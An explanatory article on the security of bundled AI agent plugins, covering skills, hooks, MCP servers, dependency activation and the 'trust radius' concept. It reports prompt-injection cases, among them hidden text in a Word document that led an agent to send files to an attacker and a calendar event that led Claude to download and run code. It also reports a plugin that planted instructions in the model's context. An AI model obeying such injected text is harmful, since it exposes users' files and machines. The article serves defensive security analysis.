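# The Trust Radius of Bundled Agent Plugins: What One Approval Activates

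## What an agent plugin is

An agent plugin is a folder of files that extends an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a failing test opens the relevant files, edits them and runs the test again. A plugin can contain written instructions for the model, connections to outside tools, commands that run automatically and ordinary executable programs. The user installs, enables and updates all of these as one unit. Anthropic introduced plugins in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others have since backed a shared format for them. Most of the security questions about plugins arise because a user who wants one part of the folder also accepts the rest.

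Superpowers is a useful example because it is popular and appears harmless. Jesse Vincent and colleagues at the company Prime Radiant wrote it as a software development method for coding agents, made up of written procedures for planning, testing and reviewing code. Its page on the code-hosting site GitHub, Prime Radiant's *Superpowers*, has more than 271,000 stars, and Anthropic lists the plugin in its official catalogue. A Claude Code user installs it with a one-line command. The user wants the procedures, but the command also installs a shell script that runs on the user's machine at the start of every session, meaning each new conversation with the agent. The script, which appears in Mintlify's *Hooks system*, a guide to the plugin's code, checks the user's home directory for a folder left over from older versions, prepares a warning if it finds one, and gives the model a page of instructions.

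Prime Radiant has a good reason for including the script. The procedures have no effect unless the agent reads them, so Prime Radiant includes "some initial instructions that make sure your agent uses them". Automatic start-up is fairly common among plugins. Anthropic's *Explanatory Output Style*, which adds short lessons about the user's code to the agent's replies, starts with each new session and uses extra tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure usage. Still, a user who installs Superpowers for its text has also accepted a program, and a script that can look for one folder in a home directory could as easily read the others.

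### The parts of a plugin

The client is the software that runs the agent and loads its plugins. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot are all clients. Distinguishing the client from the model is useful because some parts of a plugin reach the model as text, while others are programs that the client starts without any input from the model.

A skill is a folder of mostly text. It contains a file of instructions for the model, named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. The security firm Pluto Security gives the example of a skill for formatting invoices. Its description specifies that the model should use it when the user mentions invoices or vendors, and the body specifies which script to run. The name and description are in the model's context, the text it is working from, in every session. The model loads the body only when it decides that the skill applies, and it opens any other files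 as it needs them.

A hook is a command or other action that the client runs when a set event occurs, such as the start of a session or the end of a file edit. A typical hook runs a code formatter after every edit. The Superpowers start-up script is also a hook. Developers value hooks because the model does not decide whether to run them. A model may overlook a written instruction to check for leaked passwords, but a hook runs the check every time. GitHub's *About hooks* suggests using hooks to scan for secrets and to approve or refuse the agent's actions by rule.

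An MCP server is a local program or remote service that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. A server for a deployment platform might let the agent check whether a website is healthy and roll back a bad release. A local server runs on the user's machine with the user's access to files and the network. A remote one runs on someone else's machine, and whatever it returns goes into the model's context.

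A plugin is a directory that holds any mix of components, such as skills, hooks and MCP servers. Its manifest, usually a file named plugin.json, gives the plugin's name and can add a description, a version and an author, but doesn't have to list the components. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, the name is the only required field, and a plugin can omit the manifest, in which case Claude Code loads whatever components it finds in the standard folders. A plugin whose manifest reads "my-plugin, adds X capabilities, version 1.0.0" could therefore contain a single text file or a dozen programs.

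Users mostly get plugins from a marketplace, a catalogue the client uses to find, install and update them. Anthropic describes its version as "a catalog, not a hosted store". Each entry gives the location from which to fetch the plugin. Anthropic's official marketplace lists Superpowers, and a separate Superpowers marketplace offers it with some related plugins. Anyone can set up a marketplace. According to *Customize Claude Code with plugins*, the Anthropic post that launched the feature, the only requirement is a code repository or web address with a properly formatted list.

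The remaining term, prompt injection, means text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Pluto Security cites a January 2026 demonstration by another security firm, PromptArmor, which hid white text in a Word document. When a user uploaded the document to Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, the agent followed the hidden text and sent the user's files to an attacker's account. Plugins give such text two ways into the model's context. A skill is itself text that the model is supposed to obey, so its author needs no trick to put instructions there. An MCP server can bring in text from people whom neither the user nor the plugin's author has ever dealt with.

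### Why developers bundle the parts

Bundling is practical because an agent may need several components for one task. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) describes a deployment assistant with a skill and an MCP server. The skill explains how an organisation prepares a release, checks service health and rolls back safely, and the server connects the agent to the deployment platform. The agent needs the server to carry out the procedure and the skill to use the platform the way this organisation does. A careful team would probably add a hook that runs the tests before any release.

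Sharing that set-up by hand is tedious. In Claude Code, each colleague would have to put the skill in one folder, the server's details in a configuration file and the hook in a settings file, then repeat the relevant step whenever somebody improved one of the three. A colleague who copies everything but the hook ends up with an agent that can deploy software without an automatic check. A bundle can therefore make an agent safer as well as more capable. Anthropic gave similar reasons when it launched plugins, saying that users wanted to share the elaborate set-ups they were building and that engineering leaders could use plugins to ensure that particular hooks ran during code review.

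Authors who wanted to reach more than one client also had to repackage their work. The skill and the server could stay the same, but each client expected a different folder layout and manifest. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) says that authors usually ended up forking the package and maintaining two copies of the same components, which then drifted apart. The database company Upstash had this problem with Context7, its documentation tool for agents. The Claude Code version had a command and a subagent (a secondary agent for a specialised job), the Cursor version had an always-on rule, and the Codex version had only skills. A user who had inspected Context7 in one client therefore knew little about what it would install in another.

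Hou and colleagues, who work at Google and are promoting plugins, say that an author with one skill does not need a plugin. To limit risk, Pluto Security similarly recommends using the smallest kind of extension that does the job.

### From Claude Code to a shared format

Claude Code plugins entered public beta in October 2025, according to AlternativeTo's *Anthropic launches unified plugin support for Claude Code in public beta* (2025). At launch, a plugin could combine MCP servers, subagents, hooks, which are commands that run automatically, and slash commands, which are shortcuts that the user types. Anthropic's list did not yet include skills. Superpowers was among the first plugins, and the programmer Simon Willison recommended spending some time browsing its repository, though probably few people do this for any plugin they install. Superpowers originally had its own skills system,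 and its start-up script looks for a folder left over from before it switched to Claude Code's built-in system.

In December 2025 Anthropic turned its skills format into an open standard, Agent Skills. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". The lack of detail does not seem to have slowed adoption. Cursor, GitHub, VS Code and several other clients were on the adopters' list immediately, and OpenAI's Codex joined a day after Willison noted its absence.

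Developers could now move a skill between clients, but not the plugin that contained it. Microsoft's code editor VS Code, for example, gained its own plugin packages early in 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Giants Back Agent Plugins for Cross-Client AI* (2026). Vercel, a web-hosting company, then proposed a common format. According to Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins*, representatives of Amazon Web Services, Anysphere (the maker of Cursor), GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI helped refine it, and the group published Agent Plugins 1.0 on 6 August 2026. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026).

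The new format standardises only skills and MCP servers, and leaves hooks, permissions and trust to each client. It has not replaced the older formats. Anthropic was not on the founding committee, and Kirschner's launch list of compatible clients did not include Claude Code. In August 2026 the maintainers of Apache Magpie, a project that distributes skills, were shipping two kinds of manifest because no single kind worked in every client. "Plugin" therefore still refers to several similar kinds of package, and the same package may do more in one client than in another.

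### The term "trust radius"

Pluto Security introduced the phrase "trust radius" in a 2026 guide to Anthropic's skills, connectors and plugins. It defines the trust radius of installing a plugin as "the union of every primitive it contains", where a primitive is a component. The term is not a formal standard, and Pluto has a commercial interest in plugins looking dangerous, because it sells companies a platform for monitoring and blocking AI tools, plugins and skills (Pluto Security, *Rule The AI Atmosphere*). But other sources support the facts behind the definition. Anthropic itself tells users of plugins that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026), written for the software company Red Hat, explains that in Claude Code this means full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys.

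A user of Superpowers trusts its skills not to mislead the model and its hook not to misuse the user's account, and the trust radius is the union of the two. Adding a component to a plugin can widen this union but never shrink it. One component often accounts for most of it. A single hook can do everything the user's account can do, so a plugin with forty skills and one hook deserves the scrutiny that the hook requires, even if all forty skills are harmless. Pluto Security likewise concludes that the standard of review should match the largest grant any component requires. If anything, the union understates the trust required, since one component can pass its output to another.

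According to Pluto's guide, approving a plugin also means approving the author of each component and the operators of any remote servers, whose text will reach the model. If a plugin comes from a code repository and its author sets no version number, Claude Code treats every saved change to the source as a new version. It therefore makes sense for "trust radius" to cover everything a user relies on by approving one plugin: what it can do, the parties behind it, the text it brings to the model and its later versions.

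The history of Vercel's own plugin is a good reason to count later versions. The plugin gives coding agents guidance on Vercel's products, and at launch Vercel described a system that fed the model relevant text through seven hooks. In spring 2026, a developer using it in Claude Code on a project unrelated to Vercel saw the agent ask for permission to share the text of prompts. The question looked like it came from Claude Code, but according to TechRadar's *'That felt wrong'*, the plugin had placed instructions in the model's context telling it to ask. The developer read the source code and found that in every project, whatever the user answered, the plugin sent a device identifier and system details at the start of each session, plus the full text of shell commands.

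According to Vercel's documentation from late July, the start-up hooks now add their text only in empty folders and in projects that use Vercel or related tools, and the plugin doesn't collect prompts or shell commands. It still sends Vercel a daily signal that it is in use and the name of each of its skills that the agent loads, unless the user turns this off with an environment variable.

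## What one installation switches on

Vercel's plugin could affect unrelated projects because Claude Code normally loads an active plugin into every session. According to Anthropic's *Plugins overview*, a plugin works only after a settings entry turns it on, its files are copied to disk, and a session loads those files. One install command usually does all three.

### From the catalogue to a running session

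A marketplace entry points to a plugin's files and can also change what the plugin contains. Under Anthropic's default rules, the owner of a marketplace can add skills, commands and subagents to a plugin that somebody else wrote. If the entry and the plugin both define hooks for the same event, the entry's hooks replace the plugin's. A developer who reads a plugin's source repository before installing it may therefore not see everything that will load.

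The user then runs the install command. Inside a Claude Code session, this opens a screen that describes the plugin and lets the user choose its scope, meaning where it will be active. User scope covers every project on the machine, local scope covers one repository for one person, and project scope covers everyone who works in a repository. With project scope, each collaborator still has to install the plugin on their own machine. The equivalent command in an ordinary terminal skips the screen and, according to Anthropic's installation guide, applies user scope unless the user specifies another.

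Claude Code copies the plugin's files into a cache in the user's home directory, which keeps each version separate. Anthropic says it does this for security and verification. Claude Code doesn't copy files outside the plugin's own folder, and it skips links that point outside the marketplace, so a plugin can't use a link to pull system files into its copy. These rules don't limit what the plugin's hooks can open once they are running.

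For some plugins, even fetching the files involves running a program. Their marketplace specifies an installation command, which Claude Code shows the user and asks them to accept. Users who install plugins from a script can accept in advance with `--yes`.

Next, Claude Code records the plugin as enabled in the settings file for the chosen scope and asks for any values the plugin needs, such as an access token. An author can ship a plugin that stays off until the user turns it on, which Anthropic suggests for plugins that add cost or connect to an external service. Plugins are on by default, so users get this extra step only if the author includes it.

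Claude Code looks for a plugin's components in a set of standard folders and in any other locations that the manifest gives. A custom path for commands replaces the standard folder, a custom path for skills adds to it, and hooks and servers from both places merge. Anyone who wants a full list of a plugin's hooks has to read the standard hooks file, the manifest and the marketplace entry. Paths in the manifest must stay inside the plugin's folder, except that the manifest can give a web address for a packaged MCP server. The plugin's folder then doesn't contain that server's code.

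Activation used to be a separate step. In July 2026, Anthropic's guide told users to run a reload command after installing a plugin. By November, Claude Code was activating some plugins as soon as it had installed them, and for others it ran the reload itself when the plugin screen closed. It warns the user and leaves the plugin pending only if the reload would invalidate the prompt cache, the stored processing of the conversation so far that makes later requests cheaper. This is more convenient for nearly everyone, but a new program may be running moments after the user picks a scope.

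From then on, the plugin loads whenever a session starts in a project that its scope covers. Claude Code starts the plugin's MCP servers and monitors, runs any session-start hooks, and adds the names and descriptions of the plugin's skills to the model's context. Other hooks run when their events occur.

Plugins can also load in a session without an install command. If a user or their organisation turns on a plugin in a claude.ai account, Claude Code syncs it in the background at start-up. A plugin folder saved in the user's personal skills directory loads in the next session. If the folder is in a project's repository instead, Claude Code loads it only after the user grants workspace trust, the approval needed to load components from a project.

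### What each component can do

After installation, the main remaining check is the client's permission rules, the settings that determine which of the agent's actions need the user's approval. A comparison of the components in Anthropic's reference shows that these rules cover actions the model chooses, but mostly don't cover what the client starts on the plugin's behalf.

| Component | What triggers it | Who decides | Privileges | Later prompt |
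|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A task that fits its description, or the user typing its name | Model or user | Adds text to the model's context; the agent can run its scripts | None for the text; permission rules cover any commands that follow |
| Subagent | A task the main agent hands over, or a mention by the user | Model or user | The tools its file allows, but no hooks, MCP servers or permission mode of its own | Permission rules cover its actions |
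| Hook | An event, such as a session start or a file edit | Client | Shell commands have the user's full access | None for each run |
| Local MCP server | The plugin becoming active, then each session start | Client starts it; model calls its tools | A program with the user's full access | Permission rules cover tool calls, not what the program does by itself |
| Remote MCP server | The plugin becoming active, then each session start | Client connects; model calls its tools | Runs on the operator's machine and receives what the agent sends | Sometimes a sign-in; permission rules cover tool calls |
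| Language server | Work on a file type it covers | Client | A separately installed program with the user's access | None, but the user must install the program first |
| Monitor | Session start, a plugin reload, or first use of a named skill | Client | A shell command with the user's full access and no sandbox | None |
| File in `bin/` | A shell command that uses its name | Model | Whatever the agent's shell commands can do | Permission rules for shell commands |

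The split probably reflects the purpose of permission prompts. Clients ask the user to approve the agent's actions because a model can misread a request or follow an injected instruction. A hook does exactly what its author wrote, so there is no obvious reason for a client that already treats the author as trusted to ask again. That reasoning is fine if the user chose to trust the author with a program, but weaker if they thought they were installing some text.

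One approval can let a hook run very often. Anthropic's September 2026 reference lists 33 events that can trigger a hook, three more than in July. For example, a hook can run when the user submits a prompt, when the agent is about to use a tool, or when the client switches to another model. It can run a shell command, send the event's data to a web address, call a tool on an MCP server, ask a model a question, or start an agent to check something.

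In Claude Code, a plugin's local tool server starts when the plugin becomes active and runs alongside every session, so the server's code runs even if the model never calls it. A server that needs configuration starts only after the user has filled in the settings. It's less clear whether the user gets a separate warning about the server. Anthropic's general security guidance requires trust verification for new MCP servers, except in non-interactive runs, such as those in scripts. But the plugin reference describes bundled servers as starting automatically, so it is safer to assume that installing the plugin is the only approval they need.

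Monitors, a newer type of component, are shell commands that run in the background and pass each line of their output to the model. In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitor follows an error log so that the agent can react to a failure without the user asking it to look. Claude Code runs monitors without a sandbox to limit their access to files and the network. Monitors are still experimental and run only in interactive terminal sessions.

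A monitor that is already running continues until the session ends, even if the user disables its plugin. Other components can also stay active for a while, because Claude Code leaves a change pending if applying it would invalidate the prompt cache. The user then has to force a reload. Anyone who disables a plugin because it is behaving strangely should also end the session.

The `bin/` folder holds executables. While the plugin is active, Claude Code adds this folder to the agent's PATH, the list of places where its shell looks for programs. The user's own terminal is unaffected. The agent can then run the plugin's programs by name alone. Permission rules still apply, but a user who sees a request to run `bump-version` can't tell from the name which plugin supplied the program or what it does.

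Language servers, which analyse source code and report errors, are a milder case because the plugin supplies only their configuration. The user installs the server itself separately, such as Pyright for Python. The configuration is still worth reading because it specifies which program on the machine to start and which arguments to give it.

Subagents are the only component that Anthropic has deliberately restricted. For security reasons, a subagent from a plugin can't define its own hooks or MCP servers or set its own permission mode. These restrictions stop a subagent's file from loosening the rules it works under. They do less to limit the plugin as a whole, because its author can include the same hooks and servers as separate components.

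By November 2026, Claude Code also had a more powerful kind of hook. Anthropic's hooks reference describes these hooks as JavaScript functions that Claude Code calls inside its own process. A plugin that includes them is a "mod". According to Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*, mods can draw parts of the interface, run work on a timer, message other sessions, and reach files and the network. They can also rewrite a tool call or answer it themselves. If the agent asks to read a file, it could receive the mod's answer instead of the tool's.

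### Plugins that bring other plugins

A plugin's manifest can list dependencies, other plugins it needs to work. Dependencies save authors from copying each other's components and let a fix to a shared plugin reach everyone who uses it. When a user installs a plugin from a marketplace, Claude Code also installs and enables its dependencies at the same scope. The success message lists them only after they are installed.

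Enabling a plugin also enables its dependencies, their dependencies, and so on down the chain. This happens even if a dependency's author ships it turned off. For example, an author might leave a database plugin off by default because it connects to an outside service. If the user enables another plugin that depends on it, Claude Code writes an explicit "on" setting for the database plugin, even though its author meant for the user to turn it on separately.

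Removing dependencies is harder than adding them. Claude Code won't let the user disable a plugin while another active plugin depends on it, but it offers a command that disables both in the right order. Uninstalling the main plugin leaves its automatically installed dependencies in place unless the user adds the `--prune` option or runs `claude plugin prune` afterward. Since Claude Code gave each dependency its own "on" setting, a leftover dependency presumably keeps running.

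### An invented example: release-helper

In a hypothetical example, a developer named Maya wants help with changelogs, the lists of changes that accompany new versions of software. She finds a plugin called release-helper in a marketplace and installs it at user scope. Nothing in the plugin is malicious or unusual. It depends on a second plugin, commit-style, which keeps code and commit messages consistent.

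After Maya's one approval, the following components are active:

- Two skills from release-helper, `write-changelog` and `prepare-release`, and one from commit-style, `commit-messages`.
- Two hooks from release-helper. One checks for unreleased changes at the start of each session. The other runs before every shell command and blocks a release if the tests have failed.
- One hook from commit-style, which reformats a file after every edit.
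- A local MCP server that builds the software. It is already running, with access to everything Maya's account can reach.
- A remote MCP server belonging to a deployment company. It may ask Maya to sign in before its tools work.
- An executable, `bump-version`, which the agent can now run by name.

Maya installed the plugin for one skill, but it came with nine components. Five of them activate without the model choosing them: the three hooks, the local server's process and the connection to the remote server. The build server starts on activation, the formatter runs at the next edit, and the release check runs before the agent's next shell command. The session-start hook doesn't run until Maya opens a new session or resumes an old one.

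The next day, she opens a personal project that will never have a release. Because she chose user scope, the session-start hook and the build server run there too. Claude Code may prompt her for approval before the agent runs `bump-version` or calls a deployment tool, but the formatter will rewrite her files without a prompt.

A week later, Maya decides to write her changelogs by hand and uninstalls release-helper. Her files keep changing format after each edit because commit-style is still installed. She might well blame Claude Code, since she never chose commit-style herself.

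### What Agent Plugins 1.0 covers

In a client that loads only the shared format, release-helper would do much less. The Agent Plugins specification limits the portable components to skills and MCP servers and fixes where each must be in the package. Plugins can still include hooks, but only in a directory that belongs to a particular client, such as `com.example.client/hooks`, and other clients ignore that directory. Hooks aren't portable because, according to the specification, they are still too client-specific for a stable shared rule. Kirschner adds that clients don't yet have consistent security models for them.

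The format also has no field for dependencies and no equivalent of Claude Code's `bin/` folder. A portable release-helper would therefore consist of two skills and two servers. Its author could still include `bump-version` as a script inside a skill, but commit-style would not be installed with the plugin. A client might load even less, because it can support only skills and still conform to the specification. If one server fails to start, the client must still load the others.

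Leaving out hooks removes several automatic triggers, but it doesn't lower the highest level of access a plugin can have. A local MCP server is a program, and it can do whatever the client lets its process do. Clients must reject any path in the package that leads outside the plugin's folder, and the server's program must be either inside that folder or one that the system can find by name. However, the specification says these path rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess or restrict paths supplied at runtime". Once the server is running, it can try to open any file.

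The rule about commands is similarly limited. A server's configuration must name a single program, not a line of shell code. But `bash` is a valid program name, and an author can put a script in the arguments. Clients must not check those arguments as package paths. The rule wouldn't stop a hostile author, but it makes packages behave more predictably across clients, which seems to be its purpose.

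The specification does not require plugins to declare permissions or carry a signature, nor does it require clients to get consent before installing a plugin or starting a server. The manifest permits ten fields, including name, version, author and licence. Clients must report and ignore any other top-level field, so a conforming client would have to ignore a "permissions" field listing everything the plugin needs. An author could put that list in an area reserved for one client, but other clients would ignore it.

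The specification makes user authorisation a firm requirement in one case. An MCP server's configuration can include headers, which are extra information that the client sends when it connects. If the server redirects the client to a different web origin, the client must not forward those headers without the user's explicit authorisation. The specification also requires encrypted connections to remote servers and forbids passwords or keys in the configuration. These are sensible protections for data in transit, but they don't affect what a plugin may do on the user's machine.

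The omissions are deliberate. Kirschner argues that no single specification should try to solve every interoperability problem, and a narrow scope is a reasonable way to get competing companies to agree on a first version. A permission field that clients enforced differently might also mislead users more than having none. For now, though, a plugin's conformance to Agent Plugins 1.0 is evidence of how its author arranged the files and almost no evidence about whether it is safe to run.

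### Codex, Copilot and Cursor

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex differ most in how they treat hooks. Installing or enabling a plugin in Codex doesn't make its hooks trusted. According to OpenAI's *Package your plugin*, Codex skips them until the user has reviewed and trusted their current definition. If Maya installed a Codex version of release-helper, its session-start hook and release check wouldn't run until she had reviewed and trusted them. The skills would be available immediately, but the servers might need setup or a sign-in first. OpenAI notes that the user's existing approval settings still apply.

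What a plugin can activate also depends on where it comes from. OpenAI bars plugins with hooks from its public directory, so users get hooks only through plugins they install manually in the Codex desktop app. It also expects the MCP servers in public plugins to be remote. Developers whose server runs locally must put it online or contact OpenAI about an alternative. A plugin from the public directory therefore won't usually start a program of its own on the user's machine, though the agent can still run scripts from the plugin's skills. A local marketplace is less restrictive, and its owner can mark a plugin as installed by default.

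A plugin author can support both clients without writing everything twice, because Codex accepts Claude-compatible manifests and gives hooks the same path variables as Claude Code. The same hook script could therefore run in the first Claude Code session but not run in Codex until someone reviews it.

GitHub announced in August 2026 that Copilot supports the shared format in VS Code, its command-line tool and the Copilot app. A portable package therefore gives Copilot users its skills and MCP servers. Copilot also has hooks, but they are outside the shared format, and a hook in a directory reserved for Claude Code or Codex would have no effect in Copilot.

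Cursor also loads portable packages, and its own plugins can include rules, which the shared format lacks. Upstash's Context7 plugin, for example, has an always-on rule, which is text that Cursor gives to the model in every session. A command or skill, by contrast, is used only when the user or the model calls on it. The rule runs no code, but it influences the agent from the first message, even in sessions where nobody needs documentation.

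## How components in one bundle extend each other's reach

Pluto Security's definition of the trust radius puts a page of text and a shell script into the same set. As a formula, it is short. If a plugin has components c₁ to cₙ, and P(c) stands for everything that component c can do, the plugin's powers are:

P(c₁) ∪ P(c₂) ∪ … ∪ P(cₙ)

The symbol ∪ means union, so a power counts once even if several components have it. Pluto Security's wording covers only what the plugin itself contains, but Claude Code enables a plugin's dependencies with the same approval, so the list should include their components too.

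This union measures how much damage a plugin could do if every part of it became malicious. The user also relies on parties, outside text and later versions. These grow in different ways, so the table counts them separately. The split into four quantities is an analytical device that neither Pluto's guide nor the Agent Plugins specification uses.

| Quantity | What it counts | In release-helper | Upper limit |
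|---|---|---|---|
| Powers granted | What the components can do | Everything Maya's account can do on her machine, plus the deployment tools once she signs in | Roughly the user's own access |
| Parties relied on | People and organisations that can change what the components do | The authors of both plugins, the marketplace owner, the deployment company | None |
| Untrusted text admitted | Sources whose words can reach the model | Whatever the deployment company's server returns, including text it got from others | None |
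| Time covered | How long the approval lasts, and for how many versions | Until Maya removes both plugins | None |

### Why powers stop growing

In terms of powers, extra components enlarge the trust radius only up to a point, although Pluto's advice to use the smallest kind of extension suggests that each one enlarges it.

Claude Code has an optional sandbox that confines the agent's shell commands, but according to Anthropic's documentation, hooks and other programs the client starts keep the user's full access even when the sandbox is on. Once one hook has that access, no other component on the same machine can add to it. Release-helper gets full access through its session-start hook alone. The build server and the formatter from commit-style could also read all of Maya's files, but that hook already could.

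The ceiling applies only to the machine, and some components reach beyond it. When Maya signs in to the deployment company, she creates a new credential, which adds the ability to release software. An access token that a plugin requests during set-up has the same effect if the user creates it specifically for the plugin. If Maya had already stored her deployment credentials on the machine, the sign-in would add much less, because a hook could probably have used them already.

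So a reviewer can't judge how much damage a plugin could do by counting its components. But most plugins aren't malicious, and for those the union is an unlikely worst case. The formatter has Maya's full access and only uses it to reformat code. It is more useful to ask who could redirect that access. A second or third component can change the answer, because each one may bring in another party or another entry point where somebody else's code or text can get in.

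Extra components also make more work for a reviewer, especially if they are of different kinds. A reviewer can run a code scanner over a hook's script. Red Hat's guide warns that such scanners can't analyse the prose in a skill, so a person has to read it, and that three harmful lines in a thorough 200-line skill are easy to miss. With a remote server there may be nothing to read, because its operator can change what it returns without touching the plugin's repository. Release-helper needs all of this work. A plugin of nine short shell scripts would probably be quicker to check, even though it could do just as much on the machine.

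### What extra parties add

Suppose release-helper depends on five parties: its own author, the author of commit-style, the marketplace owner, the deployment company and the maintainer of a code library that the build server uses. Suppose also that each has a 2% chance per year of suffering a compromise, such as a stolen password. The 2% is invented to make the arithmetic easy. If the five are independent, the chance that none of them suffers a compromise in a year is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. The chance of at least one is therefore:

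1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

That is nearly five times the figure for a single party, even though the powers on Maya's machine haven't changed. The chance of a compromise also grows over time. If the rate stayed constant for three years, the chance of at least one compromise would be 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%.

The five parties probably don't fail independently. If one developer wrote both release-helper and commit-style, a single stolen password would give an attacker both plugins. Maya would then be relying on four parties, and the yearly chance that at least one fails would drop to about 7.8%. With five parties at 2% each, that chance must be between 2%, if they always fail together, and 10%, if no two fail in the same year.

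The sum also ignores that some compromises are worse than others. An attacker who took over commit-style could put new code on Maya's machine. One who took over the deployment company could misuse whatever access she had given it and change the text its server returns, but could run something on her machine only through the model.

These figures depend on the number of parties, and bundling doesn't always increase that number. A company that writes its own skill, hook and server is one party however many components it ships. Maya would have relied on more people if she had collected the same functions from five unrelated developers without a bundle. Dependencies increase the number more clearly, since they can add an author the user never chose. After Maya uninstalls release-helper, she still relies on the author of commit-style and the marketplace owner. At the same invented rate, that leaves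 her with a risk of about 4% a year from a plugin she has forgotten.

### How components act on one another

Maya's one approval activated nine components, which form 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 possible pairs. Without the commit-style dependency, there would have been seven components and 21 pairs, so its two components added 15 pairs. Most of the 36 pairs are inert. For example, the formatter and the check for unreleased changes will probably never affect each other. But a careful reviewer would still have to check every pair.

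In the most ordinary interaction, a skill directs the model to another part of the plugin. The text of `prepare-release` might instruct the agent to run `bump-version`, build the software with the local server and then call the deployment server. This is legitimate and is the main reason to package the parts together. Red Hat's guide describes a similar chain, in which a skill invokes a command, which calls a script, which reaches an MCP server, with one consent to install covering every step.

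Using a skill can also start a program. In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitor starts the first time the model uses a skill called `deploy`. The model has only decided to read some instructions, but the client also launches a background command.

A skill can also affect components in other plugins. Pluto warns that an author could write a skill description that tells the model to prefer that skill over other tools for every request. If the model complied, it might not use a tool the user had carefully chosen.

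Servers also send text to the model. Say Maya asks why a release failed, and the deployment server returns an error log. If the log records requests from the public, a stranger may have written part of it, and those words reach an agent that can build and deploy software. Normally the agent has to call a tool before a server can return anything. A plugin can remove that step by declaring a channel, such as a bridge to a chat app, that lets its server inject messages into the session.

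Hooks interact with almost everything because they respond to events no matter which component caused them. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code passes a hook the details of the event that triggered it. Release-helper's test check therefore receives the text of every shell command the agent is about to run, including commands that come from other plugins' skills. A hook that runs before tool calls and has no filter would receive nearly every call, along with whatever the agent was sending to other plugins' servers. Plugin hooks also run inside subagents. Hooks can also feed text to the model, and Pluto found that Anthropic's Hookify plugin passed it files from the user's project.

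Pluto's test for dangerous combinations comes from Simon Willison, who coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Different components can supply each of these. In release-helper, the build server can reach Maya's files, while the deployment server brings in outside text and receives whatever the agent sends it. Pluto says that prompt injection then becomes unavoidable. That seems too strong, because the model still has to follow the injected text, but the combination is a good reason to review the plugin as a whole, since someone who checked each server separately could reasonably approve both.

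### LayerX's calendar test

The security company LayerX demonstrated this kind of interaction in February 2026 with Claude Desktop Extensions, which are MCP servers that users install in Anthropic's desktop app with one click. They aren't Claude Code plugins, but a plugin's manifest can include a server in the same package format. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reports that the extensions run without a sandbox and with full privileges on the user's machine.

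The test used two connectors, one that reads Google Calendar and another, Desktop Commander, that can run code on the machine. LayerX created a calendar event called "Task Management" with instructions to download code from a repository and run its build file. The researchers did not hide or disguise the instructions. They asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it for me". Claude read the event, passed its contents to Desktop Commander and ran the code.

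Desktop Commander could already run any command before the calendar connector was added, so the ability to read a calendar added essentially nothing to the union of powers. But the connector also let a large group of people try to direct those powers, since anyone able to get an event into the user's calendar could now do so. This made Desktop Commander much more dangerous. The main weakness of treating the trust radius as a union is that it misses this added danger.

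LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, and rates it 10 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. LayerX researcher Roy Paz assigned the score himself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The user count doesn't show how many people had both a connector that reads outsiders' text and one that runs code. LayerX calls the attack reliable without saying how many trials it ran, although it notes that small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

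LayerX reported the problem to Anthropic, which decided not to fix it. Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", because users configure local servers themselves and grant them permissions. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack works only on users who have intentionally installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. In its account, LayerX stresses that no confirmation prompt appeared, but doesn't mention that the user would have had to turn prompts off first.

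That is a substantial omission, and it makes the finding less alarming than the headline. LayerX still has a point about the default. A user who lets a code-running tool work without asking for approval has probably thought about their own requests, but may not have considered that a calendar invitation could supply the command. LayerX argues that the user should explicitly consent at least once before any calendar data passes to such a tool. This rule would interrupt some legitimate work, such as an agent that runs a script at a time set in the calendar, but the protection seems worth one extra question.

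The connectors in the test were installed separately, so components don't have to come from one bundle to interact like this. If Maya adds an unrelated plugin with five components, her nine become 14 and the 36 pairs become 91, of which 45 link an old component to a new one. When components come in a bundle, its publisher chooses the combination. LayerX's hypothetical victim had at least chosen to install a tool that runs code. Maya wanted help with changelogs and got a build server and a connection to an outside company in the same package, so it would be harder to say that she installed those tools intentionally. The tools would still need permission to run without prompts, which is Anthropic's other condition, so she would be protected unless something in the bundle supplied that permission.

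### When the bundle contains only skills

A plugin made up entirely of skills starts with much less than the user's full access. Its skills can include instructions to delete a folder or upload a file, but the model may refuse, and even if it complies, the client may still ask the user for approval. Because no skill starts with full access, adding more skills after the first can still extend the plugin's reach. For ordinary skills from a careful author, this limited starting access is an advantage over hooks, and it supports Pluto's advice to choose the smallest extension that works.

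In Claude Code, however, a skill can also approve tool use in advance, through the `allowed-tools` setting at the top of its file. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the agent can use the listed tools without asking during the turn in which the skill is invoked. The approval ends when the user sends another message and resumes if the skill is invoked again. Despite its name, the setting doesn't restrict the agent to the listed tools, and all others remain available under the usual rules.

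A skill can use this field to approve a script from its own plugin. In Anthropic's example, a skill for drawing charts instructs the agent to run a bundled script and pre-approves that exact command, so the script runs without a prompt. If `prepare-release` did the same for `bump-version`, the agent would run the program without asking Maya. This is convenient for a tool that runs many times a day, but it lets the skill's author decide whether the agent asks the user first. A user's own rules to refuse a command, or to ask first, still take precedence.

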